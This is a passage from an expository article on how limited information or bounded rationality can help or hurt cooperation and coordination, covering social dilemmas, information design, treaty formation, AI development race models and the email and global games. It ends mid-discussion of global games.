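# When Knowing Less Helps a Group: Limited Information and Bounded Rationality in Coordination and Cooperation Games

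## Games, information and what counts as a better outcome

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what other people choose. Someone deciding alone never loses by getting free information, but players in a game can, and in some games all of them end up worse off for knowing more. Economists, biologists and philosophers have found such cases in theory, computer simulations and laboratory experiments, along with many cases in which more information helps. Most of the games involved are of two kinds. In a cooperation game, or social dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. In a coordination game, each player wants to do what the others do, and the danger is that everyone settles on a worse option when a better one is available.

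### Two small games

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard cooperation game. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police arrest Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both keep quiet, they face only token firearms charges. The payoff table replaces the prison sentences with points, where more is better. Silence is called cooperating and confession is called defecting. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

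| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. So both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. As the encyclopedia entry points out, a player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defecting is better. Two prisoners who will meet once and choose at the same moment therefore don't need to know anything about each other's character or plans.

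Changing only the 5 produces a coordination game. The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave the other and catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| Defect (hare) | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the simplest version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) also allows a hare to be worth more when the other hunter hunts stag, since nobody then competes for the hare. Here it is worth 2.5 in that case and 1 when both hunt hare. The game is still a stag hunt because hunting stag together is worth more than either hare payoff, and both hare payoffs are worth more than hunting stag alone.

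A hunter does best to match the partner's choice, earning 3 rather than 2.5 if the partner hunts stag and 1 rather than 0 if the partner hunts hare. Mutual cooperation (both hunt stag) and mutual defection (both hunt hare) are therefore both equilibria. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant because it gives each player the most. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks stag with probability 2/3 and earns 2 on average. This equilibrium is unstable, because the smallest shift in that probability in either direction tips both players towards one of the other two.

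Suppose the other hunter cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 2.5q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 1.5q. Cooperating is therefore better only when q is above 2/3. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats the two moves as equally likely, expects 1.5 from the stag and 1.75 from the hare, and chooses the hare. This makes mutual defection the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game with two players and two actions is the equilibrium whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to choose either one. Both hunters earn more if both cooperate, but whether each should cooperate depends on how much they trust the other.

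Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that players choose between two plans, always defecting, or cooperating until the other defects and then always defecting. With the payoffs in the first table, two players on the second plan earn 7.5 each on average over the whole run. If a constant defector meets a player on the second plan, the defector earns 6.5 and the other earns 1.5. Two constant defectors earn 2.5 each. These payoffs make the choice between the plans a stag hunt. Skyrms, using slightly different payoffs, concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of cooperation into the problem of trust without solving it. What players know about one another therefore matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma too.

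### What a player may not know

A player may not know the payoffs, as when a firm cannot tell how its profit will respond to a change in price. A player may also not know the state of the world, a fact outside the players' control on which the payoffs depend, such as how much pollution a lake can take before the fish die. Modellers often treat these two kinds of ignorance alike, though the state is usually the same for everyone, while payoffs can be private to one player. Players may also not know each other's types, such as whether another player returns favours or defects every time. In a repeated game, a player may see the others' past actions badly or not at all, and economists call what players can observe of those actions monitoring. A player may also not know how long the game will last, and so cannot tell whether the current round is the last.

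The remaining kind is ignorance of what the others know. John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967–68) includes it among the uncertainties covered by a theory for players who are unsure what game they are in and assign probabilities to the possibilities. It matters in the stag hunt because I will hunt stag only if I am confident enough that you will, and you will only if you are confident enough that I will, so each of us has to form a view of the other's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says it aloud. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the lateness becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone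 knows it, and so on without end.

A public signal is information that every player sees and knows the others see, like the remark in the classroom. A private signal reaches only one player. Two players can receive private signals with the same content and still be unsure what the other knows. Even a long exchange of confirmations may not remove this doubt, as in Ariel Rubinstein's email game.

All of these are gaps in a player's information. Bounded rationality instead means limits on memory, calculation or foresight, which can affect even a player who has all the information there is. The distinction came up early in the study of these games. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. In theory, both players should defect in round 100, since nothing comes after it. Nothing done in round 99 can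 then affect round 100, so both should defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round. The two colleagues did not play that way. John Nash, who saw a draft of the report, commented that one could not expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves.

Flood and Dresher's players knew the payoffs and the length of the game, but they did not reason backward from the last round, or perhaps did not believe the other player would act on that reasoning. A flawless reasoner who does not know which round is last has nowhere to begin the backward argument. Cooperation can survive in both cases, but announcing the final round would affect only the flawless reasoner. Real cases combine limited reasoning with limited information. In the centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop, the backward argument requires a lot of knowledge even with only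 four moves, because each player must know, among other things, that the other knows that the first knows the payoffs.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

A person wins $6 for correctly naming the colour of a card that is equally likely to be red or black. A blind guess earns $3 on average. Following a witness who reports the colour correctly three times in four raises the average to $4.50, and seeing the card raises it to $6. Someone who has seen the card could also imitate the witness by telling the truth three times in four and lying otherwise, so they can achieve anything that someone with only the witness's report can.

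David Blackwell generalized this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which treats a source of information as an "experiment", a procedure whose results have different probabilities in different states of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can do at least as well as a person using the other. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever adding random noise to the results of the first experiment reproduces the results of the second. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. The full theorem, that the two conditions are equivalent in finite problems, is usually credited to his 1953 paper, for example in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020).

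Free information never hurts a person, because they can ignore it if they have no use for it. This holds if the person maximises expected utility (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), meaning that they weigh each outcome's worth by its probability and pick the action with the highest total.

### Why the argument fails in games

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a two-player version of the card game, taken from Bassan and co-authors. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then Player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, Player 2 does best to say the opposite of Player 1's guess, and each can expect $3 on average. When both have seen the card, both name the true colour and each gets $2, a third less than they could expect when neither knew it.

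If the players agreed to ignore the information, each would have a reason to cheat. Suppose they agree that Player 1 will guess blindly and Player 2 will take the other colour. Player 1 can cheat by naming the true colour, which raises the payoff from an average of $3 to $6. Player 2 can cheat by taking the other colour for $6 when Player 1 is wrong and matching for $2 when Player 1 is right, which averages $4. The teaching site Game Theory 101 describes this as an effect on credibility, because others would believe an uninformed player's promise to cooperate but may not believe an informed player's. Uncertainty about payoffs can have a similar effect when players who do not know which of two games they face respond to the average of both.

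Information can also harm a player who does not act on it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, give the case of games with an advantage in moving first, where the second player suffers from seeing the first one's move. For example, suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other watches, the leader makes 6, because it can count on the follower to cut back to 3, its best reply. The price drops to 3, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, so the follower would be better off if it were known not to look.

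The harm arises because the leader knows that the follower will see the leader's output. A follower who spied in secret would see the leader make 4, make 4 in reply and earn the usual 16. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, raised an objection based on this kind of reasoning. Neyman argued that the classic examples compare the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are placed inside one larger game of incomplete information, a player whose own information improves while everyone else's stays the same is never worse off in equilibrium. Liu, in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, also finds a non-negative value of information after relaxing the assumption of common knowledge. I think the objection is right about the source of the harm.

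It matters less to anyone deciding whether to publish a fact to a whole group, because publishing changes what everyone knows about everyone else and so replaces one game with another.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, information that only one player receives never hurts that player, but information that both receive can hurt one of them. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give a game with two equally likely states in which the first player's expected payoff is 1/3 when neither player knows the state and 1/4 when both do. The second player gains what the first loses, so their total payoff is the same in both cases.

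More information is also safe when players' interests agree closely enough. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) describes a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. In these games only one combination of payoffs is efficient, so the same combination is best for everyone. The stag hunt meets this condition because both hunters do best when each gets 3. The prisoner's dilemma does not, because a player can get 5 only by defecting alone, which is bad for the other player. So in a stag hunt with known payoffs, learning more does not remove the good equilibrium. It may still change which equilibrium the hunters reach, and the result does not cover that.

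### What "better" can mean

The value of information is the change in some outcome when players receive it, so ignorance helps a group when that value is negative. Whether ignorance helps depends on which outcome is measured. Economists mostly add up the players' payoffs. Biologists and experimenters often report the cooperation rate, the share of choices that are cooperative. When a group has to collect a certain amount to avoid a loss, the natural measure is how often it reaches that amount.

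These measures can conflict. In the encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, a hare is always worth 3 and a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter. Two hare hunters earn 6 in total. If one switches to stag, the cooperation rate rises from zero to a half, but the total falls to 3. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6, but if the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, a pair who took turns exploiting each other would earn more than a pair who always cooperated. A group that raises 118 of the 120 units it needs has cooperated a great deal without achieving anything. The total also doesn't show how the payoff is divided. In the example of the two firms, the leader gained 2 from being watched while the follower lost 7.

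The outcome also affects people other than the players. When Tanya and Cinque both keep quiet, they solve their dilemma at the expense of the prosecutor and the bank. Cooperation among sellers, which the law often calls collusion, can harm customers. When the two firms choose without seeing each other, they earn 32 between them instead of 27, and their customers pay 4 instead of 3.

Some of the evidence consists of proofs about what ideal players would do under stated assumptions. Evolutionary and learning models replace those players with simple rules that spread when they earn high payoffs, so the results depend on which rules the modeller includes. Laboratory experiments use real people, usually playing for small sums. Records of markets and treaties involve real stakes but seldom allow a clean comparison. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) reports an experiment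 on players who do not know their place in the order of moves. In the theory behind it, by Gallice and Monzón, even wholly selfish players cooperate after seeing only cooperation, and defect otherwise. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) presents an evolutionary model in which trusting a partner means checking on them less often. Greater trustfulness raised cooperation in the stag hunt and lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma.

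## One-shot games in which knowing more removes cooperation

Ignorance can make cooperation possible when players who don't know the exact payoffs face a lower average gain from defecting. Suppose that two players face one of two equally likely states. In state 1, the row player earns 5 by defecting alone and the column player earns 0 by defecting alone. In state 2, these two payoffs are swapped. The other payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma in both states, with 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 0 for a player who cooperates alone.

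| Outcome | State 1 (row, column) | State 2 (row, column) | Average (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Row defects alone | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0 |
| Column defects alone | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Players who know that they are in state 1 both defect. The row player does better by defecting whatever the column player does. The column player would cooperate if the row player did, but knows that the row player will defect, and so defects too and earns 1 instead of 0. In state 2 the roles are reversed. Informed players therefore always earn 1 each, even though only one of them is tempted to defect in each state.

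If neither player knows the state, and both know this, each expects 2.5 from defecting alone, the average of 5 and 0. Mutual cooperation gives each 3, so it is an equilibrium, and the game is the stag hunt. They may not reach that equilibrium, since mutual defection is still risk-dominant. But the pair loses little by being ignorant, because the worst equilibrium gives each player 1, the same as when they are informed. If one cooperates and the other defects, their expected total is 2.5 instead of 2, though all of it goes to the defector.

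Informing one player is enough to destroy the cooperative equilibrium. Suppose the row player knows the state and the column player knows this. The row player will defect in state 1. Even if the row player cooperates in state 2, the column player averages 1.5 by cooperating (0 in state 1 and 3 in state 2) and 3 by defecting (1 and 5). So the column player defects, and the row player then does best to defect in both states. A row player who learned the state secretly would do far better, getting 5 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 from an unsuspecting cooperator. The informed player is therefore harmed by the other's awareness, as in Neyman's objection.

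Cooperation can survive when players have some information about the state. Suppose both see a forecast that is right with probability p. The player who is tempted according to the forecast expects 5p from defecting alone, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation if p is below 0.6. Cooperation is therefore still possible if the forecast is right 55% of the time, but not if it is right 65% of the time.

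### When interests coincide

In a game where both players always receive the same payoff, giving them more information can't make the best equilibrium worse. A plan is a rule for what each player does given each piece of information. A plan with the highest average payoff must be an equilibrium, because a player who gained by departing from it would raise the shared payoff above the maximum. Players who receive more information can still follow the old plan by ignoring what they learn, so their new best plan is at least as good, and it is also an equilibrium.

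The result also holds without identical payoffs. Bassan and colleagues require only that the game has a single efficient combination of payoffs once the players have the better information. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no player gets more in any equilibrium of the same game with coarser information, which lumps together cases the players could otherwise tell apart.

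The two-state example fails this condition only after the players learn the state. When they don't know it, the best outcome for both is 3 each. Once they know it, they can follow plans that were impossible before, such as one in which the row player defects in state 1 and both cooperate in state 2. That plan averages 4 for the row player and 1.5 for the column player, so they disagree about which plan is best.

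Bassan and colleagues also prove a converse. For any range of feasible payoffs in which the players disagree about the best efficient outcome, there is a game with that range in which one player prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information. This result concerns one player in a specially constructed game, so a conflict of interest doesn't by itself mean that a group gains from ignorance.

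### Choosing what to reveal

Someone who knows the state, such as a mediator or a regulator, may be able to do better than by staying silent or disclosing everything. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris developed a general method for this, called information design. The designer commits in advance to a rule that recommends an action to each player in each state. The rule must satisfy the obedience constraint, which means that a player who knows the rule, has seen their own recommendation and expects the others to follow theirs must do at least as well by following the recommendation as by taking any other action. The designer needs to consider only rules of this kind, because an obedient rule can reproduce any equilibrium outcome that other signals would produce.

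For example, suppose that a player who defects alone earns 2 in a calm state and 5 in a tempting state. The states are equally likely and the other payoffs are as before. Uninformed players expect 3.5 from defecting alone, so they defect and earn 1. Fully informed players can cooperate in the calm state and will defect in the tempting one, for an average of 2. Now suppose the designer publicly announces "cooperate" in every calm state and in half of the tempting ones, and "defect" otherwise. After hearing "cooperate", players know that the calm state is twice as likely as the tempting one. They expect 3 from defecting alone, the same as from cooperating, so they have no reason to disobey. They can now cooperate three-quarters of the time and average 2.5. If the designer recommended cooperation any more often in the tempting state, the expected payoff from defecting alone would rise above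 3 and players would ignore the advice.

Private recommendations can raise the average further, to about 2.83. The designer again tells both players to cooperate in the calm state. In the tempting state, the designer tells both players, only the row player or only the column player to cooperate, choosing at random with equal chances. A player told to cooperate in the tempting state may be facing a defector. Defecting against a defector gains only 1 (1 instead of 0), while defecting against a cooperator gains 2. This smaller gain lets the designer recommend cooperation more often. But in a third of all plays, one player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

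Obedience guarantees only that following the advice is an equilibrium, so two players who distrust each other can still both defect after the public advice to cooperate. The designer must also keep to the rule, and the players must believe that the designer will. Marina Agranov and Andrew Schotter have tested deliberately vague announcements in laboratory coordination games.

### Insurance and early news

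Suppose a coin flip gives 100 to one of two people and nothing to the other, and each person's utility is the square root of what they end up with. If they agree beforehand to split the money, each has 50 for certain and a utility of 7.07. If somebody announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share, so before the announcement each faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A certain 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each would pay up to half of their 50 to prevent the announcement.

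Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect, after Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hirshleifer studied people who trade in perfect markets and are unsure of their future endowments. He concluded that the community as a whole should pay nothing for an outsider to tell everyone the future state at once, because the news creates no goods. In the coin example, the news has negative value because it also prevents a trade that both people want.

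Early knowledge can still benefit one person a lot. Someone who secretly knew the result would agree to split only after losing, and would average 8.54. The other person's average would fall to 3.54, so the two together would be worse off than if they had agreed to split before either knew the result. The other person might also realise that an offer to split means the first has lost, and refuse. Both would then average 5 again. People can therefore put effort into finding out first, with no benefit to the community.

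This reasoning applies to trade in goods that already exist. In *social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blogger quotes Hirshleifer's passage and objects that it contradicts common sense. For most news, the objection is fair. For example, a drought forecast that arrives before planting changes what farmers grow and can make everybody richer. Timing also matters for the insurance agreement, because the announcement does no harm once the two people have signed a binding contract.

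### Treaties behind a veil of uncertainty

If agreements are easier to reach before people know who will gain, countries might do well to negotiate environmental treaties before the science is settled. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, model the idea with three countries. Countries form coalitions more readily with others like themselves, and they are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may have negative social value.

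In a numerical example of this mechanism, three countries each decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to abate. A country's payoff is its benefit rate times the total abatement of all three, minus half the square of its own abatement. Members choose abatement to maximise their joint payoff, and each outsider maximises its own. The benefit rates are 1, 2 and 3, and no country knows which it will have.

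Before learning its rate, each country expects a rate of 2. If all three join, each abates 6 units and expects a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would abate 2 while the others abated 4 each, and it would also expect 18. By assumption, indifferent countries join, so all three do, and together they earn 54. Once they learn their rates, the country with a rate of 1 would earn 0 inside the treaty and 10.5 outside it, so it leaves. The country with a rate of 2 then leaves too, because it would earn 9.5 in the remaining pair and 10 outside it. With no treaty, the three earn 29 in total.

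The result does not depend on the tie at 18, because it also holds if countries sign first and learn their rates before they choose how much to abate. A country that stayed out would then expect 17 instead of 18, so joining is strictly better. Countries join because they do not yet know their rates when they sign.

Side payments can also preserve the treaty. After learning, the country with the rate of 3 earns 36 inside the treaty and 22.5 if it leaves. It can pay the reluctant country 11.5, which is more than that country would get outside, and still keep 24.5. Total payoff returns to 54. Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, allows such payments among any number of countries and finds that negotiating before or after learning makes little difference to whether a treaty of all countries is stable. What happens when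 a country quits matters much more. A full treaty can be stable with any number of countries if the remaining members would then abandon it. If they would keep cooperating without the country that left, a full treaty fails with four or more countries, even when they negotiate before learning.

In their 2010 paper *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, which has the same title as Na and Shin's, Finus and Pintassilgo vary what countries do not know. When the uncertainty is about who benefits or who has high costs, they assume that the countries' benefit-to-cost ratios range from 1 to the number of countries. The table compares expected total payoffs when countries never learn the facts and when they learn all of them before signing.

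| What countries do not know | Without side payments | With side payments |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most from abatement | Ignorance is better | Equal with 3 countries, ignorance better with 4 to 9, knowledge better with 10 or more |
| How large the benefit is, when it is the same for all | Knowledge is better | Knowledge is better |
| Who has the highest abatement costs | Ignorance better with 3 to 7 countries, knowledge better with 8 or more | Knowledge is better |

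Learning the size of a common benefit creates no conflict. Suppose three countries have the same benefit rate, which is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they don't know the rate, a full treaty gives each country an expected payoff of 18. If they know it, they can abate more when it is 3 and less when it is 1, which raises the expected payoff to 22.5.

When the countries differ in their benefits, ignorance helps even without a treaty. Countries that know their rates are 1, 2 and 3 abate those amounts, at a total cost of 7. Ignorant countries abate 2 each, at a total cost of 6. Total abatement is 6 units either way, so the benefit is the same. With side payments and enough countries, the gain from the larger treaties that knowledge makes possible exceeds this saving. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, describe harm from learning as the exception rather than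 the rule.

Earlier work by Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph suggests the opposite, partly because the countries in their models have fewer choices. In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003), each country either abates or pollutes. Polluting earns a country 1 but damages every country by the same amount, which none of them knows for certain. A treaty then needs just enough members for them to benefit from abating together, and if one leaves, the rest stop abating.

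Suppose ten countries face a damage figure of either 0.15 or 0.45, with equal probability. If they know the figure from the start, seven join a treaty when damage is low and three when it is high, an average of five. If they never learn it, they plan for the average of 0.30 and four join. Uncertainty therefore shrinks the treaty, as Kolstad finds in general. If countries learn the figure after joining but before acting, the only stable treaty has three members, who abate only when damage is high. In other cases, Kolstad shows, learning at this stage can support a larger treaty than never learning.

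Treaty size is a poor guide to welfare here because the biggest treaties form when damage is low and abatement achieves least. Compared with a world in which every country pollutes, the ten countries together gain 8 on average if they never learn the damage figure, 7 if they know it from the start and 5.25 if they learn it after joining. Kolstad and Ulph (2008) likewise find, in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, that learning generally lowers the global welfare that treaties can achieve. Finus and Pintassilgo reach the opposite result for the same kind of uncertainty because countries in their model can adjust how much they abate. Real countries usually can too, so Finus and Pintassilgo's result seems the better guide for treaties on emissions.

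Uncertainty about winners and losers can also block an agreement. Finus and Pintassilgo contrast their work with a finding by Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, in which voters reject a trade reform that would benefit the economy as a whole. Suppose that 49 of 100 voters know they will gain 1. Of the other 51, ten will gain 1 and 41 will lose 1, but nobody knows which. Each of the 51 expects to lose on average, so the reform fails by two votes. Had everyone known the outcome, it would have passed with 59 votes. In Na and Shin's model, every country is in the same position before the uncertainty is resolved, whereas here some voters already know that they will win and the rest expect to lose.

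### Races and rivals' capabilities

Knowledge of rivals can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

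Armstrong and colleagues compare three information settings. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

- **No information.** Teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but by too little to justify the added danger in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Both teams choose full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.
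- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level equal to half of it. Weak teams take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The risk is 33%.
- **Public information.** Both teams know both capabilities. The weaker team abandons safety altogether, and the stronger one can afford only as much safety as it has lead. If the lead is 0.1, it accepts a 90% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

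The no-information setting works like the averaging example. A team that doesn't know how close the race is acts as if the race were average, and in an average race cutting corners isn't worthwhile. Learning that the race is close gives the team a reason to cut corners. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were nearly this uninformed, because the developers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

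Private information is sometimes more dangerous than public information. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 67% with public information and 78% with private information. At these values, capability matters less than risk-taking, and private information leads most teams to think they are weak enough to need to take risks. A group that can choose only between private and public information should therefore choose public information.

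Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They add luck to a race between two states through a number m that they call decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 in its score wins about 65% of the time when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

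When the race depends partly on luck and capabilities are public, states that turn out to be far apart compete less hard, while states that turn out to be close race to the bottom on safety. When m is high, a small cut in safety can decide a close race, so public information is more dangerous than private information if enmity is also high. When m is low, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and public information is safer. For the enmity and range of capabilities that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch happens at m = 6. The no-information setting is no riskier than private information at any m.

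The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues present are less persuasive than their model, because they illustrate it without testing it. They choose one race for each combination of private or public information and a small or large gap. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race with private information and a large gap. They count the space race, which the United States joined in earnest after the public launch of Sputnik, as one with public information and a small gap. But in both races the United States sped up because it thought it was behind, and it could judge the size of the gap only later.

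The no-information setting also offers governments little guidance, since it requires states not to know their own capabilities. In practice, governments choose between secrecy and disclosure, and in both models the better choice depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as enmity and the role of luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues also treat the information setting as given, though they note that real states choose what to reveal and spy on what others hide. Khrushchev's boast was meant to make a rival give up, but it had the opposite effect.

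## Private noise, common knowledge and the choice between equilibria

Players often have slightly different information, so each is slightly unsure what the others saw. In a coordination game, this small doubt can determine which equilibrium they reach.

### The email game

Two hunters live in different villages. A stag is in the forest on half of all days, and only the first hunter can see it. If there is a stag and both hunters go, each earns 2. A hunter who goes alone, or who goes when there is no stag, loses 3. A hunter who stays at home earns 0. If the stag's presence were common knowledge, there would be two equilibria, one where both go and one where both stay at home, and a hunter would do best to go if the chance of the other going was above 60%.

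When there is a stag, the first hunter's computer automatically emails the second hunter. The second hunter's computer automatically confirms that the email arrived, the first hunter's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. The average exchange lasts 100 messages, and each hunter sees how many their own computer sent. This is a slightly simplified form of the game that Rubinstein (1989) introduced in *The Electronic Mail Game*. The hunters can work out what to do one case at a time:

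1. If the first hunter sees no stag, the first hunter stays at home.
2. If the second hunter gets no email, the chance that there is no stag is 99%, so the second hunter stays at home.
3. Suppose the first hunter sees a stag but gets no confirmation. Either the email got lost, which has a chance of 1%, or the email arrived and the confirmation got lost, which has a chance of 0.99%. It is slightly more likely that the email got lost, and then the second hunter is at home. The chance of company is below 50%, so the first hunter stays at home.
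4. Suppose the second hunter gets the email, confirms it and hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely that the confirmation got lost than that the reply to it did. If the confirmation got lost, the first hunter is at home, as in step 3. So the second hunter stays at home too.

The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange. A hunter whose last message goes unanswered thinks it probably didn't arrive, and knows from the previous step that the other hunter stays at home in that case. The hunters therefore never hunt and earn nothing, even on days when both know there is a stag, both know that both know, and so on for a hundred steps. If it were common knowledge whether there was a stag, and they played the better equilibrium, they would hunt on every day with a stag and earn an average of 1 each.

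The email game is the strongest theoretical case that missing information hurts a group, but the hunters would also do better with less information. Suppose that the computers send the first email and no confirmations. It is then an equilibrium for the first hunter to go whenever there is a stag and for the second to go whenever the email arrives. The first hunter expects a payoff of 1.95 on days with a stag, because the second gets the email 99% of the time. Overall, the hunters average about 0.98 each, almost as much as with common knowledge. They can't get the same result by agreeing to ignore the confirmations, because a first hunter who notices that one is missing has a good reason to stay at home.

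*Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to more realistic message timing and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. But the result does depend on one player hearing before the other. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way. If a mediator emailed each hunter separately, and each email had a 1% chance of getting lost, a hunter who got one would be 99% sure that the other had too, and both could hunt.

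People may also reason less far than Rubinstein's players do. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite experiments in which people fail to reason through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. After ten messages, a hunter who stopped reasoning after step 3 would have no argument against going, so two such hunters could both go and catch the stag.

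### Slightly different views of the same payoffs

In the email game, the doubt starts from the one case in which going is certain to be a mistake and spreads to all the others. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, found that doubt spreads in a similar way when players see their payoffs with a little noise, and called these games global games. Morris and Shin's survey *Global Games* (2000) presents an example by Carlsson and van Damme in which two players decide whether to invest. The number θ measures how good the investment is.

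| | Other invests | Other doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| Don't invest | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If θ is common knowledge, each player does best to invest when θ is above 1 and to stay out when θ is below 0, whatever the other player does. When θ is between 0 and 1, both players investing and both staying out are equilibria.

Now suppose each player sees θ plus a private, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.07. Before seeing anything, the players regard every value of θ as equally likely. A player who sees a signal x then expects θ to be x on average, and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below x. The expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that the other player stays out.

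A player with a signal below 0 stays out, because investing would lose money on average even if the other player invested. If a player's signal is 0.05, there is a 31% chance that the other player's signal is below 0 and that the other player therefore stays out. Investing then earns at most 0.05 − 0.31 = −0.26 on average, so the player with the 0.05 signal stays out too. The same calculation rules out investing for every signal below 0.12. A player with a signal of 0.15 then stays out as well, because the chance that the other player's signal is below 0.12 is high enough to make investing a losing choice.

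The reasoning also works downward from high signals. A player with a signal above 1 invests whatever the other does, which makes investing safe enough for a player with a signal slightly below 1, and so on. Game theorists call this procedure the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Each round rules out choices that can't be best given what the earlier rounds ruled out.

| Round | Stay out if the signal is below | Invest if the signal is above |
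|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two columns meet at 0.5. A player whose signal is at the cutoff thinks the other player is equally likely to invest or stay out, so investing earns the cutoff minus 0.5 on average, which is zero only if the cutoff is 0.5. The only surviving plan is to invest when the signal is above 0.5.

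Making the noise smaller doesn't change the answer. If it is a tenth as large, the second round rules out investing only for signals below about 0.02 instead of 0.12, but later rounds still continue to 0.5. With no noise, elimination stops after the first round, because a player who sees 0.05 knows that the other player sees 0.05 too.

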